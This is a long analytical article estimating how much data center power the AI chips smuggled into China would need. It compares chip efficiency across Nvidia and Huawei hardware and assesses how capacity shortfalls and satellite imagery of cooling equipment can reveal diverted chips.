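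Measurements of real servers mostly support a gap of this size. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports a maximum of 8.4 kW from an eight-H100 server during training, 18% below the 10.2 kW rating. Newkirk and colleagues combined those measurements with published data from clusters of up to 64 servers. The highest average for any training run was 7.79 kW, or 76% of the rating, and the highest momentary draw was 8.76 kW. An idle server still used 1.8 kW. Nvidia's 2023 design guide, however, gives 10.2 kW as both the expected average and the peak, on the grounds that the servers run at or near peak continuously.

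Newer chips can come closer to their rated power (TDP). Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) found in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* that B200s and B300s drew 95% to 97% of their TDP on one image-recognition model. On some other image tasks, the B300 drew 36% to 53% of its 1,100 W TDP. These readings cover only the chips, so they don't show how close the whole server came to its rated power.

There is less evidence on whole sites. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) simulated a data center with 10 MW for computing and found that it peaked at about 7.3 MW even with every server busy. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) reconstructed the demand of a fleet of 155,410 GPUs over 185 days and found an average of 82% of the maximum. This is above Epoch AI's range, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 82% is a share of the highest load in the reconstruction, not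 of the equipment's capacity. If that maximum were 80% of capacity, the average would be 66%.

*From Chips to Grids*, by the European think tank interface, gives a much lower figure for typical utilization, 30% to 40% in clusters that many customers share. Average power doesn't fall in proportion to utilization, because idle machines still draw electricity. A server that trained at 7.8 kW for 35% of the time and idled at 1.8 kW for the rest would average 3.9 kW, or 38% of its rating. Small companies renting out smuggled servers by the hour could well have similarly low utilization, in which case 60% to 80% would overstate their electricity use. They would still need almost the same capacity, since a rented server may run at full power at any moment.

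Operators can also plan for less than the chips' rated power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster of around 83,000 GB200 chips, each limited to 960 W, or 80% of its TDP. The limit saved about 20 MW on the chips alone. Each chip ran a little slower, but the operator could fit more chips into the same power budget, which raised the cluster's total output by about 11%.

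Nvidia now sells software that moves unused power between racks. In Nvidia's tests on chips answering user requests, the software cut the power reserved for a GB200 rack from 125 kW to 90 kW without reducing output, so the same building could power 39% more racks. Owners of smuggled chips may not get this software, because Nvidia doesn't support smuggled hardware, but they can lower the power limit of an H100 or B200 in its settings. Limiting every chip to 80% of its full power would cut the illustrative stock's chip power by 72 MW, bringing its IT power down to about 0.67 GW.

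### Idle chips and empty racks

The calculation assumes that every smuggled chip is in a working server, but some aren't. Epoch AI's estimate covers chips that entered China through the end of 2025, and those that arrived in December probably hadn't been installed yet. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that legally sold chips can also take additional time to come online after delivery. Epoch AI's data center method allows three months between sale and deployment. If 70,000 smuggled chips, a quarter of the 2025 total, arrived in the last three months of the year and half were Blackwells, they would account for about 120 MW of the 742 MW. Smuggled chips may take longer than three months to deploy because they pass through several dealers.

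Operators also keep spare chips to replace failed ones. Owners of smuggled servers can't rely on Nvidia for repairs, so they may need more spares than legal buyers and may leave more broken chips unrepaired. Nobody has published a rate for either. Each 10% of the stock that is in storage, spare or broken lowers IT power by about 74 MW.

Empty racks have the opposite effect, because they leave a data center with more capacity than its chips need. For Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the number of chips the buildings could hold by 76%, the reported share of occupied racks in the area. At the same occupancy, the illustrative stock would need 0.74 GW of IT power but sit in data centers with 0.98 GW.

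Counting racks or floor space is even riskier. Nvidia's design guide allows one, two or four DGX H100 servers per rack, depending on how much power and cooling each rack gets. A group of 32 servers needs 326 kW in every case but can fill 8, 16 or 32 racks. An older Chinese data center with weak cooling could therefore use four times as many racks as a modern one with the same chips.

### How far each step moves the answer

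The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from 0.96 GW of facility power. That figure is 742 MW of IT power multiplied by a peak PUE of 1.3, the ratio of facility power to IT power across the 96 sites on Epoch AI's list (19.6 GW to 15.1 GW).

| Change | Facility power |
|---|---|
| IT overhead of 1.11 instead of 1.14 | 0.94 GW |
| Peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4 | 0.89 or 1.04 GW |
| Power limit of 80% on every chip | 0.87 GW |
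| 10% of chips in storage, spare or broken | 0.87 GW |
| Servers need 82% of their rating, as Latif and colleagues measured | 0.79 GW |
| Racks only 76% full | 1.27 GW |
| 211,000 or 1,086,000 chips (Epoch AI's 90% interval) | 0.45 or 2.3 GW |

(The 82% comes from H100 servers, and the table assumes that it also holds for B200 servers.)

Using rated server power, ignoring power limits and counting every chip as installed all make the estimated capacity too high. Using measured server power and an IT overhead of 1.11, and assuming that 10% of chips are out of use, lowers the total to about 0.70 GW, 28% below the starting estimate. Adding the empty racks raises it to 0.92 GW. This is close to the starting estimate only because of the particular values used here, and a country with fuller data centers would have a lower total.

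These errors also don't average out over a large stock, because each factor applies to all the chips. For example, if 1.14 is too high, it is too high for every H100 in the stock. A Monte Carlo simulation that drew a separate value for every site would therefore make the range too narrow, as with the vendors in the resale model.

The errors go in the opposite direction when an analyst estimates the number of chips from data center capacity in megawatts. Rated power overstates how much power each chip uses, which makes the estimate too low, while empty racks make it too high.

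The number of chips affects the capacity estimate more than any conversion factor does. The largest change among the factors, the one for empty racks, moves the estimate by about a third, while the upper end of Epoch AI's interval for the chip count is five times the lower end.

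## How does chip efficiency change the capacity needed?

For a fixed mix of chips, data center capacity rises and falls with the number of chips. For a fixed amount of computing power, it depends on which chips provide it, because newer models do far more work per watt. Dividing the IT power a chip needs by its H100e score puts different models on one scale:

power per H100e = IT power per chip ÷ H100e per chip

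A lower figure is better. The Nvidia rows below use manufacturers' ratings and Epoch AI's overhead factors. The Google and Huawei rows come from Epoch AI's estimates for particular data centers.

| Hardware | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | IT power per H100e | H100e that 100 MW of IT power supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1.45 kW | 1.45 kW | 69,000 |
| B200 in an eight-chip server | 2.3 | 2.04 kW | 0.90 kW | 112,000 |
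| B200 in a GB200 rack | 2.5 | 2.09 kW | 0.83 kW | 121,000 |
| Google chips, newest Omaha building | – | – | 0.71 kW | 141,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C and 910B, Horinger | 0.72 | 1.50 kW | 2.1 kW | 48,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, planned at Horinger | 0.49 | 1.78 kW | 3.6 kW | 27,000 |

Nvidia's B300 delivers no more 16-bit performance per watt than the B200. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, list it at 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a TDP of 1,200 W, the same as a B200 in a GB200 rack. The B300 improves on the B200 in memory, which grew from 192 to 288 gigabytes, and in 4-bit arithmetic, which H100e does not measure.

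Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, should be more efficient. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's chip roadmap reports Nvidia's claim of 5.4 times the performance per megawatt. Rubin's 4-bit speed is only 2.6 times the B300's (35 petaflops against 13.5), so peak speed could account for a 5.4-fold gain only if Rubin drew about half as much power, and recent Nvidia generations have each drawn more than the last. Nvidia is probably measuring output on a particular task, where Rubin's faster memory also helps.

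Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, which runs on Google's own AI chips, shows how newer chips reduce the power needed for the same computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, each building has about 79 MW of IT power. The building that opened in April 2024 holds an estimated 40,000 H100e, or 2.0 kW per H100e, and the one that opened around June 2026 holds an estimated 111,000, or 0.7 kW per H100e. Epoch AI projects 304,000 and 401,000 H100e for two more buildings in 2028, or 0.26 and 0.20 kW per H100e, but those projections depend on chips that Google hasn't installed yet.

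### The Horinger figures

Huawei's Horinger data center is one of the largest AI sites in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images and Huawei's chip sales to estimate that it runs about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, which together equal 81,000 H100e (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). Epoch AI puts the site's current IT power at 170 MW, which gives 2.1 kW per H100e.

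Cottier and Bye also give 286 MW, the capacity of four buildings, one of which wasn't yet running. Multiplying 286 MW by the area's 76% rack occupancy gives 217 MW, almost exactly what Epoch AI expects once the fourth building opens, so the 170 MW seems to cover only the occupied racks in the three working buildings. Dividing 286 MW by 81,000 H100e would give 3.5 kW per H100e and make Huawei's chips look much less efficient than they are.

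The 2.1 kW figure also mostly reflects the power Epoch AI assumes for each chip, because it estimates how many chips the available power would support instead of counting them. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C's TDP as 700 W. With Epoch AI's usual overhead factor of 1.74 for non-Nvidia chips, that would mean 1.22 kW of IT power per chip and 1.6 kW per H100e. Power figures for a complete Huawei system support the higher figure of 2.1 kW.

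### CloudMatrix 384 against Nvidia's rack

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks so that they work almost like one machine. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis in April, compares it with the GB200 NVL72, Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Each 910C is about a third as fast as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, and Huawei makes up for this by using five times as many. The table adds power figures from Tom's Hardware.

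| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 1.7 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9 |
| Power per petaflop | 1.86 kW | 0.81 kW | 2.3 |

Patel and colleagues give slightly higher ratios, 4.1 for power and 2.5 for power per operation. Huawei's system has 3.6 times the memory capacity and 2.1 times the memory speed of Nvidia's, but it uses 1.9 times as much power per unit of memory speed. Part of the extra power goes to the network. Nvidia's system links the chips in its rack with copper cables, while Huawei's uses 6,912 optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light and back.

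One petaflop of 16-bit speed is almost exactly one H100e, so the CloudMatrix needs about 1.8 kW per H100e. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for networking and storage outside the servers gives 2.1 kW, the same as the Horinger figure. The CloudMatrix's 559 kW may already include some of that equipment, so the match may be partly luck, but 1.6 kW now looks too low.

Newer systems have widened the gap in power per operation. Huawei scheduled the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 Ascend 950 chips, for the last quarter of 2026. Each chip can send data more than twice as fast as one in the CloudMatrix. According to Epoch AI, thousands of chips can't all exchange data at full speed at once, so performance will depend on the task and on how well software limits communication to neighboring chips.

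However, a larger system doesn't reduce the electricity needed for each operation. The 950DT, the version of the Ascend 950 with faster memory, performs about 1 petaflop at 8 bits. With the power Epoch AI assumes at Horinger, it needs more than four times as much power per 8-bit operation as a B300. At 4 bits, the B300 performs 13.5 petaflops and the 950DT only 2, so the 950DT needs nearly six times as much power per operation.

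### Replacing smuggled chips with Ascends

Suppose China had to replace all 660,000 smuggled H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate with Huawei chips.

| Hardware providing 660,000 H100e | Chips | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| B200 in GB200 racks | 260,000 | 0.55 GW |
| Two H100-class chips for every B200, as in the illustrative smuggled stock | 440,000 | 0.73 GW |
| H100 | 660,000 | 0.96 GW |
| Ascend 910C | 870,000 | 1.4 GW |
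| Ascend 950DT | 1.4 million | 2.4 GW |

Replacing the smuggled mix with 910Cs would take about 0.7 GW of additional IT power, roughly the capacity of one very large data center campus. The chips would be much harder to find than the power. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of the chips in total by the end of March 2026, and the replacement would use 96% of them.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives a smaller example, in which matching a cluster of 100,000 B200s might take 300,000 910Cs. At the power per chip used here, the B200s would need about 0.21 GW and the 910Cs about 0.45 GW.

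Electricity savings are a minor part of a smuggled chip's value to a buyer in China. One B200 does the work of 3.3 910Cs with about 3.2 kW less IT power. With a peak PUE of 1.3 and average use at 70% of capacity, this saves about 25 megawatt-hours a year. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives Chinese electricity prices of $90.70 per megawatt-hour on average in 2022 and $56 in some regions in 2025. The saving is therefore around $1,400 to $2,300 a year, compared with a black-market price of $61,100 per chip in mid-2025.

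Building costs matter more. Epoch AI assumes that construction costs $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so 3.2 kW of capacity costs about $38,000 to build. But SemiAnalysis estimates that one Chinese developer built at a fifth of the US cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus*. At that rate, 3.2 kW would cost less than $8,000.

Of the savings from using more efficient chips, needing fewer of them is worth the most. Blablová and Rahman's price-performance figure implies that an Ascend 910C costs around $26,000, so matching one B200 would take about $86,000 of Ascends. In mid-2025 a smuggled B200 cost less than that, but by November 2026 sellers were quoting $3 million for an eight-chip B300 server, or $375,000 per chip. For that price a buyer could in principle get 14 Ascend 910Cs, with more than four times the computing power of one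 B300. If buyers really pay such prices, they either can't get enough Ascends or need something that peak speed doesn't measure, such as Nvidia's software.

At a site with a fixed power supply, chip efficiency limits computing power. With Blackwell chips, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 205,000 H100e if the buildings could cool the denser racks. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that a leading Chinese data center would have only about 40% of the computing power of an American one with the same electrical capacity. A smuggled B200 is therefore worth more to an operator who can't expand its power supply.

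### Does power limit China at all?

Patel and colleagues argue that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". Since 2011, by their account, China has added as much generating capacity as the whole US grid has. Huawei could therefore use inefficient chips and connect more of them.

Construction in Inner Mongolia supports this. The energy company Envision built the first 120 MW of a data center campus at Ulanqab in less than a year and plans up to 800 MW of IT capacity by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. Its own wind farms are supposed to supply over 60% of the electricity for the first two phases, with batteries covering some calm periods. At 800 MW, the campus would have slightly more than the 0.7 GW needed to replace the smuggled mix with 910Cs.

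Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took the argument further on a podcast in April 2026, asking why China couldn't simply connect four or ten times as many chips, "because energy's free". ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China makes weaker chips and fewer of them. It adds that Chinese companies would have to pool their computing power more than any American lab does, which is hard while they compete with each other.

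For Huang's argument to hold, Huawei would have to make several times as many chips as Nvidia. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei chips and 5.9 million Nvidia chips. Huawei's chips would provide 880,000 H100e of computing power against Nvidia's 23 million, or less than 4%, and Huawei's share reaches only 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. To make four times as many chips as Nvidia, Huawei would need about 16 times its current output.

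High-bandwidth memory is the tightest constraint on that output. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of it before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million Huawei chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the total, the 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, use a slower type. Epoch AI estimated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as its domestic suppliers provide in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

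DeepSeek's plans show the same shortage at a single site. TechNode (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company wants at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for a gigawatt-scale data center in Inner Mongolia. The timing depends on Huawei's production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 of these chips in 2026, so the order would take about half of them. The 160,000 chips would need around 0.28 GW of IT power, well under the site's planned scale, and provide about 81,000 H100e.

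Power and buildings could still become a limit if chips became plentiful. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, considers a case in which the United States exports three million H200s to China in 2026. At 1.45 kW each, those chips would need 4.4 GW of IT power. China built about 5 GW of AI data centers over the previous two years, according to Ken Liu of the bank UBS, cited in *Leaders are hoping it will make up for its weakness in chips*. The H200s would have filled nearly all of that capacity.

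Liu expects another 25 GW by 2029 but says this depends on China making many more advanced chips. If the 25 GW is IT power, it could run about 12 million H100e of 910C-class hardware. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only around 1 million H100e a year by 2028 using Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Other Chinese designers would add to this, but at that level of supply most of the 25 GW would have no chips to run. For now, chip supply is a far tighter limit than power.

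### Where H100e distorts the comparison

H100e measures peak arithmetic speed, but a chip that is running a finished model often waits for its memory. To produce each new piece of text, it has to read the model's weights again. Nvidia's H20 scores only 0.15 H100e, yet its memory transfers 4 terabytes (TB) per second, faster than the H100's. If the H20, with a TDP of 400 W, has the same overheads as an H100, the ranking looks quite different by memory speed:

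| Chip | IT power per H100e | Memory speed | IT power per TB/s of memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 5.5 kW | 4.0 TB/s | 0.21 kW |
| B200 in an eight-chip server | 0.90 kW | 8.0 TB/s | 0.25 kW |
| H100 | 1.45 kW | 3.3 TB/s | 0.44 kW |
| Ascend 950DT | 3.6 kW | 4.0 TB/s | 0.44 kW |
| Ascend 910C | 2.1 kW | 3.2 TB/s | 0.47 kW |

The H20 goes from worst to best when chips are compared by memory speed instead of arithmetic speed. Huawei's position also improves. Counting only chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at about 0.5% of Nvidia's by arithmetic speed and 1.4% by memory speed.

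The planned Ascend 950 building at Horinger looks less efficient than the 910C generation when measured in H100e, because it would add 135 MW for only 37,000 H100e, or 3.6 kW each. Epoch AI scores the two generations differently, but this probably explains little of the drop. The 910C has no native 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so Epoch AI divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's, which gives 752 ÷ 989 = 0.76. Using its 8-bit integer speed gives nearly the same result, 0.77. The 950DT scores about 0.5 based on its 8-bit floating-point speed.

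However, the scoring explains little of the drop, because the 950DT is slower at peak. Huawei lists it at 547 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the 910C's formula would still give it a score of only 0.55. Huawei reduced the chip's two logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably because smaller dies are easier to make without defects.

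The building's power estimate also contributes. At 76% occupancy, a building with capacity for 100,000 chips holds 76,000, which works out to 1.78 kW per chip. That is more than Epoch AI's figures imply for the much larger 910C. If the 950DT needed only 1.5 kW, the building would need 3.1 kW per H100e.

For training, though, H100e overstates the 910C's performance. As far as Epoch AI knows, most leading developers train in 8-bit floating point. The 910C has to do that work at 16 bits, where it runs 752 trillion operations per second, 38% of the H100's 8-bit speed. It therefore needs about 4 kW per usable H100e, and the Ascend 950 building provides slightly more training compute than the 910C building.

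Peak speeds depend on how people count. Huawei's advertised 16-bit speed rose from 320 trillion operations per second for the first Ascend 910 to 400 trillion for the 910B. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that a quarter of the increase came from Huawei including a type of processing unit that it had previously left out. ChinaTalk credits the B200 with about 10 petaflops at 8 bits, twice Epoch AI's figure, probably because it didn't halve the advertised speed. Repeating that mistake would double the estimated H100e of every smuggled B200.

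Chips also fall short of their peak performance by different amounts. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by DeepSeek in which a 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance, although its peak is 76% of the H100's. By that measure, the 910C needs 2.5 kW to do the work of one H100. The 910C may do better on tasks that suit it. Tom's Hardware describes a paper claiming that the CloudMatrix, running DeepSeek's R1 model, produced more text per unit of peak speed than Nvidia chips did with SGLang, a common program for serving models.

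Software can matter more than any of these hardware differences. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis tests in which the same GB300 rack produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per chip with one program and 9,228 with another. This nearly fivefold difference is twice the gap in power per operation between the CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack.

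## Can data center capacity reveal diverted chips?

If a company buys AI servers that would need far more power than its data centers can supply, the surplus servers must be in storage or in someone else's hands. US officials have applied this comparison, called the shortfall test, to the Thai buyer in the Supermicro case, and the government's advice to chip sellers includes a simple version. The test doesn't require a detection rate. Analysts would also like to reverse the test and find smuggled chips by measuring data centers inside China, but that is much harder.

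### The Thai buyer

The test comes down to one formula:

surplus chips = (IT power needed − IT power available) ÷ IT power per chip

Prosecutors allege that the buyer, reportedly the Bangkok company OBON, bought about $2.5 billion of servers. With Epoch AI's 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, and the power per chip from Nvidia's server ratings, the servers would need:

- H100s and H200s: 40,000 × 1.45 kW = 58 MW.
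- B200s: 40,000 × 2.04 kW = 82 MW.
- IT power: 140 MW.
- Facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4: 196 MW.

The chip mix barely affects the power estimate, although it greatly affects the H100e total. If OBON had bought only H100s, the chips would need 145 MW of IT power, and if it had bought only B200s, they would need 136 MW, because the two chips draw about the same power per dollar. The assumed price per watt matters more. Epoch AI's data center cost model assumes $26 billion of servers and networking per gigawatt of IT power, and at that rate $2.5 billion corresponds to only 96 MW.

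*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) puts OBON's power requirement at over 100 MW and Thailand's total data center capacity at a few hundred MW. Engadget gives the same figures but says the second covers only AI data centers. The difference matters because ordinary data centers are already full of other companies' equipment. If Thailand's total data center capacity had been 300 MW, OBON would have needed about two-thirds of it.

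OBON itself described a much smaller project in May 2024, when it said it would put Nvidia servers in a small data center in Bangkok, according to The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). The data center's size is unknown, so the next table uses several possible sizes.

| IT power available to OBON | Chips it could run | Surplus chips | Surplus H100e |
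|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 5,700 | 74,300 | 131,000 |
| 50 MW | 28,600 | 51,400 | 91,000 |
| 70 MW | 40,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| 100 MW | 57,100 | 22,900 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI's lower figure for the scheme, in which half of the servers reached China, implies that OBON could have run the other half. That would take 70 MW, which is a lot for Thailand. Bloomberg's *Thai Data Center Project Gets Record $880 Million Loan* (2026) describes the largest loan ever made to a Thai data center project, for a 100 MW campus near Bangkok that two other companies were still developing in May 2026. If the 100 MW is facility power, the campus would have about 71 MW for computing equipment. OBON would have needed about that much capacity at least a year earlier to run half of the servers.

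### What else could explain a surplus

A shortfall in data center capacity doesn't by itself show that chips were smuggled, because they may be waiting for a building. In January 2026, Elon Musk said that Colossus 2, his company xAI's AI data center in Tennessee, had reached 1 GW. According to ITC.ua's *Илон Маск снова преувеличил* (2026), Epoch AI found cooling for only about 350 MW, too little to run 550,000 Blackwell chips at full power even in winter. At 2.09 kW each, those chips would need 1.15 GW, so the site could have run less than a third of them at full power. Nobody suspected diversion, because xAI was visibly still installing the cooling. A Thai project of that kind would also have had a large building site, and people would have noticed it because Thailand's data center market is small.

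Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips are a harder case. They would need about 96 MW of IT power with Epoch AI's assumed mix of chips, but none if they were in the company's warehouses, as Nvidia says. A buyer can also rent data center space in a neighboring country, so a fair test has to count capacity outside the buyer's home market. The alleged OBON purchases were spread over two years, so a comparison at one date could miss buildings that opened later.

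The test can also miss diversion. A buyer with plenty of capacity can sell chips and leave its racks half empty, or install the chips, pass an inspection and then take them out. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* cites a 2025 report by The Information that DeepSeek had used thousands of chips dismantled overseas and brought into China. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment at the time. Electricity bills would be a better check than a single inspection, since empty racks and non-working replica servers use no power.

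### The official warning signs

The US government published its version of the test on May 13, 2025, in BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. It lists 11 "red flags" that should make a seller suspect diversion. The tenth is a data center that "does not or cannot affirm" that it has the infrastructure to run the chips, such as power, cooling or physical space. Several others concern location, such as an unknown installation address, or a customer who orders more chips than one person could use and gives only a home address.

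BIS also advises sellers to obtain a written statement from the data center that it can operate the servers, and to visit the site or send an independent auditor. It wants closer scrutiny of data centers that can run more than 10 MW of AI servers, because they could train AI models for Chinese companies. Ten megawatts of IT power is enough for about 6,900 H100s or 4,900 B200s. The remote-access rule of November 2026 sets a much lower threshold for rented compute, 758 H100s, which corresponds to 1.1 MW.

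A red flag doesn't prohibit a sale. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that ignoring a red flag may be evidence that the seller had "reason to know" of a violation, and that BIS may then hold the seller liable. The seller therefore has to ask further questions and keep a record of the answers.

Nvidia disputes that the missing capacity was a warning sign. According to Engadget, a spokesperson called a startup's growth plan in a friendly country "an opportunity for America, not a 'red flag' to be feared" and argued that startups can borrow against servers to secure data center space. Startups do sometimes buy hardware first, but the scale makes this a weak defense here. At Epoch AI's construction cost of $12 billion per gigawatt, OBON would have needed about $1.7 billion of buildings for 140 MW, nearly twice the record Thai loan. The guidance also weighs against Nvidia, because the test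 in the guidance is whether the data center *has* the power and cooling, and a building that doesn't exist yet can't have them.

Nvidia has a better argument about dates. BIS presented the list as new in May 2025, at the end of the weeks in which $510 million of servers allegedly went to China, so sellers could not have ignored it in 2024. They could still have calculated how much power the servers needed, which takes a few minutes with the servers' power rating.

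The version BIS published is also easy to pass, because a seller can meet much of it by collecting a signed statement from the buyer. A diverter willing to stage replica servers would presumably sign a false statement. BIS only recommends site visits and audits, and it gives sellers no method for converting an order into megawatts.

### Measuring a data center from above

A seller can ask a customer for its power capacity, but outside analysts often have to estimate it from satellite images, mostly by looking at the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, which a large data center has to release outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains what to look for in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Cooling towers have large round fans, backup generators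 are plain rectangles in neat rows, and a similar building with only trucks around its edges is probably a warehouse.

Epoch AI turns these features into computing power in four steps.

1. Identify the type of cooling unit, then count the units and their fans and measure them.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted this relationship to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
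3. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead", because power supplies and lighting give off heat too. The result is IT power.
4. Decide which chips the site probably uses and divide the IT power by the power each one needs.

The overhead in the third step must be between 1 and the peak PUE, because the cooling has to remove more heat than the computing equipment produces but no more than the whole facility produces.

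Google's site in Omaha offers a check on the first two steps. One building there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or 30 MW per tower. Google's permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one cooling tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

- 144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons.
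- 48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW.

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but the permit confirms only the cooling capacity. A cooling capacity of 210.5 MW would imply 175 to 210 MW of IT power at an overhead between 1 and 1.2, more than twice the 79 MW that Epoch AI lists for each building at the site. Google may have installed spare towers or sized them for later chips, and Epoch AI evidently relied on other evidence for the IT power. An analyst with only the image would have overestimated the number of chips by a factor of two or more.

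### When does a building count as running?

Finished cooling equipment may still be switched off, so Epoch AI also looks for signs of use. At Huawei's Horinger site, it relied on small details in a handful of high-resolution images, which Epoch AI lists by date:

| Image | What was visible | Buildings judged to be running | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 11, 2025 | Building 1 complete, colored smears on some fans | 1 | 42 MW |
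| March 5, 2026 | Water vapor above Building 1; none above Building 4, which still had a crane over it | 1 | 42 MW |
| May 12, 2026 | Building 4 complete, smears on its fans, cars parked in front | 1 and 4 | 87 MW |
| August 18, 2026 | Building 5 complete, smears on some fans | 1, 4 and 5 | 170 MW |

The smears appear because many satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, and a spinning fan moves in between. They show that a fan is turning, but not how much heat it is removing or how many racks are full. To account for empty racks, Epoch AI uses the 76% rack occupancy reported for the area.

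The dates are approximate, since Building 4 could have started at any time in the ten weeks between the March and May images. Building 5 alone accounts for about 40,000 H100e, half of the site's estimated total, so misjudging a few fans can change the result a lot. The next start date, for Building 2, is based on a local government announcement that put the building's completion filing at around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers, which gives a start date of December 22 and a total of 216 MW.

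Epoch AI left out the northern part of the campus, where the cooling doesn't look dense enough for AI. According to Xataka, it also compared its cooling estimate of 286 MW for four buildings with the capacity of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The three figures are similar in size, although they don't measure quite the same thing, because a substation also powers the cooling and generators may cover only part of the load.

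### How accurate is the cooling model?

Epoch AI estimates that its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For a site estimated at 100 MW, that range is 71 to 140 MW, enough to run 49,000 to 97,000 H100s.

The evidence for the 1.4 figure is fairly thin. Epoch AI knew the true cooling capacity in two cases, and the model was almost exactly right in both. When compared with other figures, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, so it should be less accurate at new sites. Based on product specifications, the error could be as large as a factor of two in either direction, because the same cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how the operator runs it.

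The largest published mistake came from the first step. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 GW. A cooling tower evaporates water and can remove far more heat than a dry unit with similar fans. Epoch AI caught the error because the estimate was absurdly high for a building of that size, but the same mistake at a smaller site might produce a believable number.

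Some buildings have few of the features the model relies on. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet they can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Envision's Ulanqab campus runs air-cooled and liquid-cooled servers on a single water loop and has no conventional central chiller plant. These buildings still need equipment to remove heat, but a model fitted to ordinary chillers and towers may misjudge that equipment.

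An error of 40% would hardly matter in the Thai case. If OBON had 10 MW and analysts estimated 14 MW, OBON would still be short by more than 120 MW. In China, though, smuggled chips would be a modest addition to a large legal stock, so a 40% error could easily hide them.

### Why the same building fits several answers

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a data center. The Federation's own report accepts that chips can't be seen from space, but defends the images as a way to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. Two sites in China suggest that Heim and Pilz are right about chip type. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* puts Alibaba's site in Hebei province at 169 MW of IT power, almost the same as Horinger's 170 MW. Yet Epoch AI estimates only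 32,000 H100 equivalents at the Alibaba site and 81,000 at Horinger, because it assumes H20s at the first and Huawei chips at the second.

At the power per H100e given earlier, 169 MW could support any of the following:

| Chips in the building | H100e |
|---|---|
| H20 | 31,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 80,000 |
| H100 | 117,000 |
| B200 in eight-chip servers | 188,000 |

The cooling would look the same in every case, so it doesn't account for the sixfold range. Epoch AI infers the chip type mainly from data on which chips each company owns, which works well for Google or Microsoft. The method necessarily fails for a site with smuggled chips, because the records wouldn't list those chips and the analyst would assume the site held legal ones.

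Measuring Alibaba's data centers can't settle the dispute over whether it received smuggled Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's sources allege that some of OBON's servers went to Alibaba, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba denies any business with OBON or Supermicro and told The Star that it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers.

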